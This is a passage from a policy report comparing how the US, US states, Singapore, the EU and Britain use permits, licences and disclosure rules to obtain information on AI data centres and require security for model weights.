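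The requirements for electricity grids were more general. Investments under the grid resilience grants in the 2021 infrastructure law "should be in alignment with" recognised cybersecurity standards, including the mandatory ones for the North American power grid. The Smart Grid Investment Grants of 2009 required every recipient to carry out a comprehensive cybersecurity plan.

These programmes show that attaching security conditions to federal money is normal. The institute offers no evidence on whether the conditions prevented any thefts or attacks, and requiring a plan does not guarantee a good one. The CHIPS Act is the closest match, because it protects a company's own technology and lets the government reclaim the subsidy if the company stops complying. A faster permit has no such built-in remedy, because the government cannot take back time a developer has already saved. The security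 terms would therefore need to be part of a loan, lease or licence that lasts beyond construction.

### The standards and their limits

The institute would start with existing standards:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CMMC Level 3, from the Defense Department | Sensitive unclassified information held by defence contractors, against state-backed hackers |
| FedRAMP High | Sensitive unclassified government data in commercial clouds |
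| NIST SP 800-171 | Controlled unclassified information on systems outside the government |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level, from the cybersecurity agency CISA | Access to data, with each user limited to what the task requires |
| NIST Secure Software Development Framework and its AI supplement | Vulnerabilities introduced while developing software and models |
| NIST FIPS 140-3 | Modules that encrypt and protect sensitive data |

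The three standards in the top three rows, including FedRAMP, exist to protect government information, so a contract would have to extend them to a company's own model weights. The institute admits that even the full list is not "a complete and well-targeted set of security measures" against the most sophisticated attackers, those at the top of RAND's SL1 to SL5 scale.

Some of the missing protections did not exist yet. In a March 2025 submission to the government, the Institute for Progress (2025) noted that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, was available for a rack of NVIDIA's newest chips but not robust enough for a whole cluster. Leading chips were also vulnerable to physical tampering and to attackers who read their electromagnetic emissions. The institute called for research on these problems and for a pilot data centre with very high security.

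The institute therefore also proposes that intelligence agencies help operators directly by advising them on threats, screening staff, tracking equipment shipments and testing the sites by attacking them. Private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the best state hackers, and money alone does not solve that problem. The proposal would make permits more predictable, but the security requirements would change as officials learned what worked, so a developer could not know all its obligations when it signed.

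### Secrecy and the neighbours

The institute also proposes using NEPA's protections for classified information to restrict public access to environmental reviews. One benefit, it says, is that opponents would find it harder to challenge a project in court without the details. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by the institute's Tim Fist on rebuilding.tech, also presents the protections as a way "to shield projects from legal challenges".

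Withholding the environmental review would conflict with transparency, because on federal land without local zoning it may be one of the few public records left. Withholding it would hide the layout of substations from saboteurs, but it would also hide figures on water use, noise and emissions from nearby residents, who need them to check whether the developer is keeping its promises.

The legal precedent does not fit commercial data centres very well either. The institute relies partly on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a Supreme Court case about Navy facilities that could store nuclear weapons. The government had an obvious reason to classify whether the weapons were there, but it would find it much harder to justify classifying the noise of a company's cooling towers.

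Tiered disclosure would avoid most of the conflict. Agencies could publish a site's emissions, water use, noise and total load, and show the detailed layout and security plan only to cleared officials. The institute does not propose such a split. Its plan would involve the government more closely in a site's security but could leave the public with less information about the site.

### When permits are fast anyway

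Offering faster permits in return for security only works if the government can withhold them from developers who refuse the terms. Trump's order of July 2025 offered large data centres faster federal review without requiring them to protect their models. A developer that can get fast review without security terms has no reason to accept them. The planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is twice the minimum size of a Special Compute Zone, and its FAST-41 coverage did not depend on model security. The government has lost some of its leverage, though it can still offer its land, loans and priority for equipment in return for security.

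There is a serious case for faster permits even without security conditions. *Build AI in America* (2025), published by the AI developer Anthropic two days before Trump's order, projected that a single training run would use a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. Construction could take two years, so a site opening in 2028 would need its main approvals by 2026. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically took four to six years, and Anthropic wanted to cut that to two or three.

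Anthropic proposed studying the general environmental effects of data centres before sites are chosen, so that each later review would have less to cover. It also proposed building on land leased from the Departments of Defense and Energy to avoid state and local zoning, and using Title I of the Defense Production Act as a last resort to make utilities connect important sites. Its report recommends cybersecurity rules for imported grid equipment, which might contain backdoors, but no security conditions for the data centres themselves.

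Faster permits could still improve security if they keep frontier training in the United States. The Institute for Progress argues that American intelligence agencies can defend a site at home better than one abroad. Security terms could therefore make a model less safe if they were so burdensome that its developer moved training to the Gulf. That risk is a good reason to keep conditions proportionate and decide on them early, but a weaker reason to have none, because most of Anthropic's measures would save just as much time with security terms attached. A site has no model weights to steal during construction, so an agency could approve building quickly and require proof of security before training begins, as long as the lease or loan still let it refuse permission to train.

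### When the developer builds on private land

According to the institute, NEPA applies to data centre projects that use federal land or receive federal funding. A federal wetlands permit can also trigger it. A developer that avoids all three has no NEPA review to speed up, so it would gain nothing from a promise of faster review. To some extent, the government would be offering to shorten a delay that comes with accepting its land or money.

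Private sites can also be built quickly, as Abilene was. A developer with a willing county and a supply of electricity would gain little from a zone, and could avoid the security terms by building outside one.

Priority for turbines and transformers is probably the strongest offer the federal government could make to such a developer, because it is valuable at any site. Officials could reserve it for companies that meet the security terms, but this depends on Title I of the DPA, which the House bill would restrict. The federal government also cannot offer to shorten state and local delays that it does not control.

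## US state laws that make data centres disclose

A developer that builds on private land with its own money can avoid federal leases and most federal environmental review. It still needs a county's permission and, usually, a grid connection, and state law governs much of both. In 2026 California and Texas began using these approvals to collect information about data centres, mainly because residents were angry about power, water and noise. Some of this information would be useful to an AI regulator, though neither state set out to oversee AI.

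### Secret talks, shell companies and unnamed tenants

Developers often ask officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before discussing a site. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes how such agreements hid a tech company's negotiations with state and local officials in Louisiana. Residents of Boyce, where construction is under way, objected that the talks had been kept from them.

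Data centre developers use code names and shell companies, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*. A shell company can apply for a permit without revealing who owns it. In Mooresville, North Carolina, commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project because they did not know which company was behind it, according to *Pre-Approval Transparency Mechanisms*, part of the AI Now Institute's model local rules. The institute is a research group critical of the tech industry.

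Sometimes the developer does not know who will use the site either, because it applies for permits before it has found a tenant. The tenant may then sell computing to other companies. AI Now gives the example of Palantir, which uses Amazon's data centres through Amazon's cloud business but does not appear in any permit file. AI oversight requires knowing which company is training a model at the site, which could be the owner, the tenant or one of the tenant's customers.

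### California's seven laws

*Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the seven data centre bills that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 21 September 2026. Three of them (SB 1168, SB 886 and AB 2383) deal with electricity rates and make data centres pay for their grid connections and upgrades. SB 887 ends data centres' blanket exemptions from state environmental review, which should make more documents public, although projects that meet water and energy standards can still get a streamlined review.

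Under AB 2469, a local government cannot approve a new or expanded data centre until the developer discloses its projected water use. AB 2619 requires operators to report their water sources and their estimated or actual consumption.

AB 1577 covers energy. According to CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026), which carries the official digest, a data centre's owner or operator must report to the California Energy Commission on a schedule the commission sets. The reports include the site's location and size, the fuel its generators burn and its power usage effectiveness (the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers). When applying for a discretionary permit, the owner or operator must also give the local agency the site's expected annual energy consumption and noise levels.

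The commission can use a site's power usage effectiveness to work out its IT load from its total power draw, and so estimate its computing power.

The public will learn much less than the commission, which publishes the data once a year in anonymised and aggregated form. Neither the commission nor a local agency may reveal the energy consumption of a data centre's customer. The digest mentions no fine for failing to report. The commission may be able to enforce the duty in other ways, but the law's enforcement looks weaker than that of AB 2469, which makes the permit depend on disclosure.

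California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a water disclosure bill in 2025, citing the risk of imposing rigid reporting rules that nobody fully understood the effects of. By July 2026, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed having an AI data centre in their community.

### The Texas audit

Texas acted by a governor's directive instead of a statute. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, the organisation that runs most of the state's grid. No project was to move forward until the audit was finished. In his letter ordering the audit, Abbott complained of incomplete compliance with a usage survey that state law already required (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

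ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new load, more than five times the state's record demand. Around 90% came from data centres, though much of the total is probably speculative. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project must disclose: its public subsidies, power supply, water use and cooling technology, measures to protect neighbours, and "ownership and controlling interests". The law firm Gibson Dunn points out, in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), that the governor's letter does not specify how detailed the information on corporate structure must be. A shell company could perhaps comply by naming only another shell company as its owner.

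ERCOT (2026) divided the work into two reviews with very different penalties. The first checks whether projects of 75 MW or more qualify for "Batch Zero", a one-off study of large loads waiting to connect. ERCOT sends its questions through the local utility, and the developer backs its answers with legal declarations called attestations. Some developers must attest that they have an end-use customer for the power. ERCOT can then ask for the contract with that customer, along with organisation charts, ownership documents and purchase orders for equipment. It can also inspect sites due to switch on before April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but ERCOT disqualifies a project if it fails the check or its developer does not respond.

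ERCOT asks developers about their customers to find out which projects are real, since a developer with a signed tenant is more likely to build. But this is the closest that any of these states' measures comes to a tenant disclosure rule.

The second review, of "community impact", applies to projects of 25 MW or more and collects the information on Abbott's list. Abbott had threatened to deny connection to any project that failed to comply, and Gibson Dunn told clients on 14 August that answers would be mandatory. According to *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026), state regulators conceded to a legislative committee five days later that they had no explicit authority over these topics and would rely on voluntary attestations. ERCOT plans to name the projects that do not respond, but only in a confidential version of its report.

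ERCOT also wants to publish each project's water use, electricity demand and noise. By 3 December, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*). Some of the others may have answered ERCOT privately, which should become clearer when it files its reports on 10 December. But a state that wants site-level data to be public will evidently have to require disclosure.

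The Texas legislature could supply the missing authority in 2027. It could also keep the sales tax exemption for data centres only for developers that disclose. Such tax breaks are worth a lot to developers, so this would give them a strong incentive to disclose without changing the grid rules. A senior member of the committee wants to repeal the exemption, but full repeal would remove that incentive.

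### Limits on non-disclosure agreements

Tom's Guide reported in August 2026 that states were starting to ban non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) around data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen had urged states in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) to curb what it calls Big Tech's abuse of NDAs.

An NDA ban lets council members tell residents what they know about a project before there is an application to read, but it does not make the developer tell them anything. A shell company's lawyer could attend every meeting without naming the client and still comply. To be much use, the ban needs to be paired with a rule requiring developers to disclose who owns them. The penalty also matters, because a developer loses little by asking for an NDA if the state only makes the agreement unenforceable, but would be much more careful if it could lose its permit.

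Developers defend the agreements as a way to avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules", according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. The concern has some merit, because a large project can move a listed company's share price, and an official who hears about it early could trade on the news. But that risk ends once the project is public. An agreement that expired when the developer filed its first application would cover the sensitive period and still leave residents time to respond.

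### Vindman's bill and a city's power to revoke

Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on 29 October 2026. As Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, describes it, operators would report to the Energy Information Administration, the statistics agency of the Energy Department, which would publish information on existing and proposed sites. They would have to disclose:

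- who owns the site
- how much energy and water it uses, and any supply costs that could reach other customers' bills
- whether the owners signed NDAs with public officials
- whether union workers helped build it
- whether it is within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, home or national park

A company that did not report, or whose report was incomplete or misleading, could be fined up to $1 million a day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay for a 100 MW site works out at about $1.5 million a day. Refusing a grid connection is therefore a harsher penalty than the maximum fine even for a site of that size, and perhaps ten times harsher for a gigawatt site. But the fine still works after the site has opened, when cutting off the power would be a drastic step.

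The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. An earlier House bill, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require operators to report energy and water use to states or federal agencies. Even if a bill passes, it might take a while to produce data, because an agency generally needs months to get clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it can start collecting information (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

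Cities can act sooner. AI Now's model rules would require applicants to name the developer, shell companies, operators and financiers, and would require the city to reject proposals that are not transparent enough. Some cities already have parts of these rules. Tucson, Arizona, requires all project documents to be public 90 days before any public meeting, and Atlanta will not reconsider a rejected application for 24 months.

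AI Now Institute's *Post-Approval Transparency Measures* would require monthly public reports on an approved data centre's water and electricity use. The city could fine the operator, revoke its conditional use permit or withdraw its certificate of occupancy, the document that allows people to use the building. This would make an ordinary permit more like a licence. AI Now warns that a city may have to amend its zoning code to raise the fines and should check whether it can legally withdraw occupancy. Few cities would close a $38 billion site over a late noise study, so the fines would probably be the main incentive to comply.

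### What the forms leave out

| Information | California laws | Texas audit | Data Center Oversight Act | AI Now's model rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise | Expected levels | Mitigation measures | Not listed | Noise study |
| Owners | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, including shell companies |
| Tenants | Not listed | End-use customer, for some projects | Not listed | Operators, but not their customers |
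| Number and type of chips | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Use for AI training | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Security measures | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The bottom three rows are empty because these measures are meant to protect neighbours and electricity customers, who have little need to know how many chips a data centre holds. Biden's order, since revoked, covered training and security, but only for data centres on federal land.

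A regulator could roughly estimate a site's computing power from its reported IT load, and an air-cooled site is unlikely to hold the densest AI racks. But neither IT load nor cooling type shows which generation of chips the site has or whether it trains models.

### Which fields would be cheap to add

Chips are the easiest thing to disclose. The questionnaire that ERCOT (2025) uses for large loads already has a menu for the type of load and a line for a detailed description, "including new technologies and large equipment". A developer could add the model and number of its chips in a few minutes. If it doesn't know them when it first applies, it could add them later, since some answers are already not due until the site goes into service.

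The same form could include a box for AI training. Grid engineers would also have a use for this information, because a site's power draw can swing sharply during a large training run as thousands of chips switch in unison between computing and waiting for data.

The answers would need checking. When ERCOT reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers submit to show how their sites will behave on the grid, only about 18% were acceptable the first time, even though the developers needed to get them right to connect.

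Tenants are harder to cover. Texas could ask every large site to name its end-use customer, and then any company that will control a large share of the computing. ERCOT could keep the names confidential, since it already withholds protected commercial information and critical infrastructure details from public requests. A county that puts its permit files online would be a poor choice to receive them. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Texas Senate Bill 6* (2025) lists dealing with both owners or operators and their tenants as a practical difficulty, so the form would have to state which of them must answer.

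For security, a state could ask on its form which standard the site meets and who assessed it. The security plan itself, like any detailed training plan or list of chip serial numbers, should go elsewhere, most naturally to a federal body with cleared staff, such as Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation working with the intelligence agencies. Grid engineers and county planners are not equipped to judge whether a site could keep out a foreign intelligence service, and each extra copy of the plan is another that could be stolen. The state would need only confirmation that the developer had filed with the federal body. Whether a state may also set its own security terms is a separate legal question.

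### The industry's objections

Chip counts and tenants' names are commercially valuable because a rival could use them to estimate the size of a company's next training run. Confidential filing deals with most of this problem, and California already lets operators identify information they claim is legally protected. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises developers to prepare to disclose ownership, incentives and resource use while protecting commercial information, so at least some industry lawyers expect to be able to separate the two. But California's aggregation goes further than trade secrecy requires. A competitor would learn very little from a site's total water use, and the site's neighbours have good reason to want that figure.

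Developers also worry that disclosure could help attackers. A large site's location and rough size are visible from space, so publishing them gives attackers little new information. A substation layout would help attackers more, and is better disclosed only to the regulator.

The objection about delay has the best numerical evidence. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of load and cost projects up to $15 billion. The $15 billion is about 1% of what it would cost to build all those sites at Epoch AI's rates. But the burden is uneven, because a developer with finished halls and idle chips loses far more than one still looking for a tenant. In August, 17 large projects that expected to switch on by the end of 2026 needed only ERCOT's final approval. Most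 of this delay, however, comes from Abbott's decision to stop every project until the whole audit was complete. ERCOT could have asked the same questions while construction continued and held back only the projects that did not answer.

Opponents of AB 1577 called it duplicative and a threat to smaller operations, according to Government Technology's *Legislators Weigh New Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*. Their concern about size was reasonable, because the May 2026 version described by DLA Piper (2026) required monthly reports from sites as small as 500 kilowatts. Questions about chips and training could apply only to sites of at least 100 MW, 200 times that threshold, which would exempt small operators.

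The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that more regulation could make California less competitive. None of the five largest known AI sites is in California, so the state has few frontier projects to lose and its laws will apply to few of them. Texas has more to lose because the Abilene site is already running. A developer that objects to one state's disclosure rules can look for a site in another state, which is a reason to prefer a federal reporting duty like Vindman's.

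## Singapore's data-centre licences, with the European Union and Britain for comparison

Singapore is a single city, so a developer cannot avoid its data-centre rules by moving elsewhere in the country. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, a month after the government tabled it. One regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), will license nearly every sizeable data centre in the country and attach security, reporting and energy duties to the licences. It can fine a company that breaches these duties or revoke its licence. None of the American state measures combines disclosure and security requirements in this way. However, the law has a large gap for AI, because a company that trains models in its own data centre, solely for its own use, does not need the security licence.

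### The two licences

*New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), sets out who needs each licence.

| | Security licence | Data-centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | Foundational digital infrastructure (FDI) licence | Data centre (DC) licence |
| Who needs it | Data centres with at least 10 MW of IT load that serve outside customers; cloud firms that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore | Operators of all data centres with at least 3 MW of IT load |
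| Main duties | Security measures, continuity and recovery plans, incident reports | Energy efficiency at first, possibly water and IT equipment later |

The cloud revenue is an average over three years. It includes rented computing and platforms for building software, but not finished software. A 10 MW site that houses other companies' servers needs both licences.

IT load here means the maximum power the building can supply to its computers and network equipment, so an operator cannot get below the threshold by leaving racks empty. By the rule of thumb for late 2026, 10 MW powers about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about two years to repeat the training run for Grok 4.

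The thresholds are low because Singapore's sites are small. The country's total capacity is just over 1.6 GW across about 70 data centres, including 200 MW that the government allocated only in August (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The average is around 20 MW per data centre, while Colossus 2 alone has an IT load of over 1.2 GW. About two-thirds of the 70 will need the security licence.

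Many of the buildings could not support modern AI racks anyway. An analyst at the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited in *Upgrade or retire?* (Young, 2026), says many were built for 10 to 30 kilowatts per rack, whereas a GB200 rack draws over 100. Singapore is therefore more useful as an example of how to write a licence than as a likely place to train a frontier model soon.

### What the security licence requires

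The ministry was concerned about outages. In October 2023 a cooling failure at one data centre disrupted online banking for more than 12 hours, and 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed. The government first raised the idea of a law in March 2024, according to Singapore Law Watch.

Licensees must protect the physical security and cybersecurity of their services. They must also have plans for recovering from events such as fires, floods, power cuts and misconfigured systems, and must report certain security incidents and disruptions to IMDA. IMDA will put the details in regulations and codes of practice, which it was still working on when the bill passed.

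Theft of model weights differs from an outage because an intruder copying weights would want the site to keep running normally. The licence covers cybersecurity in general, so a code of practice could require measures against theft. But the ministry set the 10 MW threshold based on which failures would disrupt Singapore's economy, and that test does not identify the sites that a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal from.

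Licensees will also have to notify IMDA of changes in ownership, with a threshold of 5%. This resembles the investor reporting in Biden's lease terms, and neither produces a list of customers. The ministry's papers mention no duty to report how many chips a site holds or whether it trains AI models. IMDA could perhaps add one, since it can change licence conditions and issue new codes.

### Whether an AI developer's own site is covered

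The ministry deals with this in a footnote to its September statement. The security licence covers co-location data centres, which house other companies' equipment, and cloud data centres, from which the operator sells cloud services. It leaves out sites used "solely for the operator's own internal purposes". The result for an AI developer depends on how it gets its computing:

| Arrangement | Who needs a security licence | What that means for the model weights |
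|---|---|---|
| Trains in its own building, with no outside customers | Nobody | No security duty under the bill |
| Puts its own servers in a landlord's building of 10 MW or more | The landlord | The duty covers the building, but not the tenant's servers |
| Rents computing from a large cloud firm | The cloud firm | The cloud firm must secure the service that holds them |
| Runs its own building and also sells access to its models | Unclear | Depends on whether IMDA treats the sales as a cloud service |

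In the first case the developer still needs a data-centre licence for a site of 3 MW or more, so the government would know about the site and its energy use, but it would have no power under the security licence to ask how the developer protects the model. Meta could run a 676 MW site, the size of Prometheus, in Singapore without a security licence if it used the site only to train its own models, while a landlord with 10 MW would need one.

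The second case matters because many developers rent their buildings. In its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), MDDI says it wants the duties to apply only to areas under the operator's direct control. That is fair to landlords, who cannot patch a tenant's servers. But the model weights are on those servers, so the tenant would need a duty of its own.

Selling access to a model is harder to classify. Revenue from platforms counts towards the revenue threshold for cloud firms, but revenue from finished software does not. A chatbot looks like finished software, while a service that lets programmers build products on the model looks more like a platform.

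Lowering the threshold would not close the gap. The July consultation paper counts a service as "major" only if its loss would probably cause widespread disruption to organisations in Singapore, but almost nobody outside the company would notice if a training run stopped. Parliament would probably have to add a second ground for licensing, such as the harm that a stolen model could do.

### Fines and timetable

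The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore, according to Lee. IMDA can also issue directions, change the conditions of a licence, and suspend or revoke it. For a large operator, suspension is probably a more serious threat than a fine.

The government expects the Act to take effect in 2027. Companies will then have six months to apply for a licence, and those that apply in time can keep operating until IMDA decides. IMDA has not yet set the efficiency limits, which will be based on power usage effectiveness, the ratio that California also collects. Singtel, the national telecoms company, told investors that one of its sites has a ratio of about 1.4, which upgrades could lower to 1.3 or less. Young reports that Singtel plans to retire an older site within a few years, though the company says it decided this before the law.

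### From bid to breach

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since rationed capacity through tenders, in which operators compete on what they promise. The bill lets IMDA turn these "strategic, economic, and green energy commitments" into licence conditions. This gives the government lasting leverage over the operator, which it would not get from granting a permit faster.

The second tender offered at least 200 MW and took applications from 1 December 2025 to 31 March 2026. Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* lists the criteria as strategic value to the digital economy, wider economic contribution and commitment to sustainability. In August the government provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia. It chose them from 20 proposals, according to W.Media's *Singapore’s DC-CFA2 winners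 announced; third CFA possible* (2026). All four promised to exceed the minimum sustainability requirements, according to *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026), a fact sheet from the Economic Development Board, the government's investment agency.

Here is how the provision could work for an imaginary winner:

1. The operator bids for 50 MW of IT load and promises to get half of its electricity from green sources.
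2. It wins a provisional allocation.
3. It applies for a data-centre licence and repeats the promise. IMDA grants the licence with the promise as a condition.
4. The site opens and fills up. With cooling and losses it draws 62.5 MW, or about 548 gigawatt-hours a year, so the operator owes 274 gigawatt-hours of green electricity.
5. It buys only 164, which is 30% of its consumption. It is now 110 gigawatt-hours short and in breach of its licence.
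6. IMDA can direct it to make up the shortfall and fine it. If the company's turnover in Singapore is S$200 million, 10% would be S$20 million. As a last resort IMDA can suspend or revoke the licence, which would idle a site worth around $1.9 billion at Epoch AI's rates.

The operator would compare the fine with the cost of the green electricity. If the missing 110 gigawatt-hours would have cost an extra S$5 million a year, a S$20 million fine would be a good deterrent. If they would have cost S$50 million, the operator might prefer to pay the fine, unless it believed IMDA would suspend the licence.

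A government could handle security promises the same way. A bidder might offer to keep an inventory of its chips for inspectors, or to let an outside team attack its systems every year, and would then have to keep that promise for as long as it held the licence. The word "strategic" may be broad enough to cover such an offer, but the published criteria do not mention protecting model weights, so bidders had little reason to make one.

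The tender gives the government a lot of leverage because operators have few other ways to add capacity in Singapore. Sixteen of the 20 proposals lost, and officials will wait 18 to 24 months before reviewing whether another tender is needed. The bidders made their offers before the ministry published its draft bill in July, so they may not have expected IMDA to enforce every promise through a licence. The next tender will be a better test of what operators are willing to promise.

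Commitment conditions generally do not apply to existing data centres. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that about 90% of operating capacity dates from before the government lifted its moratorium in 2022, so the conditions will affect only a small part of the industry for now.

### What the industry asked for

The ministry consulted on the draft from 1 to 22 July and received 25 responses. Respondents supported the bill's aims and mostly asked practical questions.

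| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Treat cloud data centres and co-location sites differently | Changed: the definition now separates them, and IMDA plans a code of practice for each |
| Limit duties to what the operator controls | Agreed: customers' own equipment is outside the landlord's duties |
| Accept existing international certifications | Agreed "where possible" |
| Avoid double reporting under the Cybersecurity Act | Agreed: where the duties are similar, one report to IMDA is enough |
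| Drop or delay efficiency rules for IT equipment | No mandatory rules at the outset |
| Raise the 5% threshold for ownership changes | Refused, with simpler reporting where control does not change |
| Allow more than six months for the transition | Six months kept for applications, with cover while IMDA decides |
| Define which incidents are serious enough to report | Left to later rules |

The refusal on ownership is the most interesting for transparency. Respondents argued that a passive fund with 5% has no real influence over a data centre. The ministry replied that banks, telecoms and power companies in Singapore already work under the same threshold, and that it wanted to see who was buying into the sector. A small stake can matter in AI if it comes with access to information, so the ministry's position seems reasonable.

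Two Members of Parliament raised a broader objection during the debate, asking whether the requirements would push investment to rival countries in the region. The tender suggests that demand for space in Singapore is still strong, but the operators who bid want to be near banks and undersea cables. A company choosing where to train a model has less need to be in any particular city.

### The European Union: two duties and no gate

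In the European Union, separate laws set a data centre's energy reporting and security duties, and a developer can build one without complying with either law.

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, which is a twentieth of Singapore's security threshold and enough for four or five GB200 racks. Operators must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, giving the site's owner, location, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. The European Commission publishes only aggregates from its database. The directive also requires operators to publish much of the information themselves, but they can withhold trade secrets, and sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

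NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers security. It applies according to a company's size, regardless of how much power its data centres draw. Data-centre and cloud providers generally fall under it if they have at least 50 staff, or if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. They must manage risks in areas such as access control, encryption and suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. For large providers, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

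The preamble to NIS2 excludes in-house corporate data centres from the term "data centre service", so the EU has much the same gap as Singapore. The EU's gap is narrower because NIS2 duties apply to the company and cover the systems it uses for its own operations. A cloud firm that trains models in an in-house data centre therefore probably has to secure that site too. A developer that sells no cloud services and rents to nobody might not be covered.

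Each EU member state has to write NIS2 into its own law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 members that they had not finished.

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap by regulating models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that threshold. These rules apply to models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them. The duty to protect the model and its infrastructure comes closer than any other European duty to protecting weights, but because it applies to models, it gives officials no say over a data centre before training is planned.

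The Commission could link permits to conditions through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it announced in April 2025. The Act's stated aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, with simpler permitting for projects that meet conditions on resource efficiency and innovation. A security condition would fit this design, but it would be weakened, as Special Compute Zones were, if developers could get fast permits without meeting it.

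### Britain: in-house sites included

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. It extends the country's existing cybersecurity rules to data centres with at least 1 MW of IT load if they serve outside customers, and at least 10 MW if a company runs them only for itself. A frontier developer's private training site would therefore fall under the British bill but outside Singapore's security licence.

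The operator would have to manage risks to its systems and report any serious incident, with a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The most serious breaches carry a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom, the communications regulator, shares oversight with the government's technology department.

The bill regulates the service of housing and powering computers. It clearly covers cooling controls and door locks, but less clearly the software that controls which researchers can download a model. Regulations or guidance could settle this. Councils, or the national government for some large projects, decide planning permission separately, and a developer does not need to pass a cybersecurity check to get it.

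| | Singapore | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security threshold | 10 MW serving others, or large cloud firms | Size of the company | 1 MW serving others, 10 MW in-house |
| Private AI training site | Not covered | Depends on the company's other business | Covered from 10 MW |
| Energy information | Part of the data-centre licence, from 3 MW | Annual report, from 500 kW | Not in the bill |
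| Highest fine | S$1 million or 10% of local turnover | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Regulator can refuse permission to operate | Yes | No | No |

### What a gate adds and costs

Without a gate, nobody has to wait for an official to approve a security plan. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delay costs a 100 MW American site about $1.5 million a day, which gives an idea of the saving. The regulator also needs fewer specialists, because it can concentrate on the companies that look worst instead of clearing every site by a deadline.

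The European fines can still be severe. If a company has $300 billion in worldwide turnover, 1% of it in Singapore, Singapore could fine it at most about $300 million, while a European fine of 2% of its worldwide turnover would be $6 billion. A global company that isn't worried about losing its Singapore licence therefore has more to fear from the European fine.

The main disadvantage for a regulator is delay. A European data centre that opens in January 2027 does not have to report a year's energy figures until 15 May 2028. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the most computing power at any one site will have grown about fivefold by then. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, will see an application before a new site starts work. IMDA will also hold both the energy and cybersecurity files, whereas in an EU country separate authorities may hold them, and neither directive requires those authorities to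 combine them.

Problems found late are also expensive to fix. Young quotes an Equinix executive who compares refitting a site in use to "changing the wheels of the plane as you are flying". The executive meant upgrades to meet the efficiency rules, but moving a wall or rerouting cables for security would be just as disruptive. A European regulator that finds a badly designed hall after it opens must either require an expensive rebuild or accept a compromise.

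A government can avoid this without delaying construction by publishing the security requirements early and withholding the operating licence until the site meets them, as nuclear regulators can. Singapore's licence could work this way for new sites once IMDA finishes its codes of practice. Until then, the four winners of the August tender must design their buildings without knowing exactly what the security licence will require.

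## US export approvals for data centres abroad

Unlike Singapore, whose licences apply to operators on its own territory, the United States can set terms for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because most advanced AI chips fall under American export law wherever they are made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can refuse a sale or approve it on condition that the buyer secures the site, reports on its use and admits American inspectors.

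### The Validated End User programme of 2024

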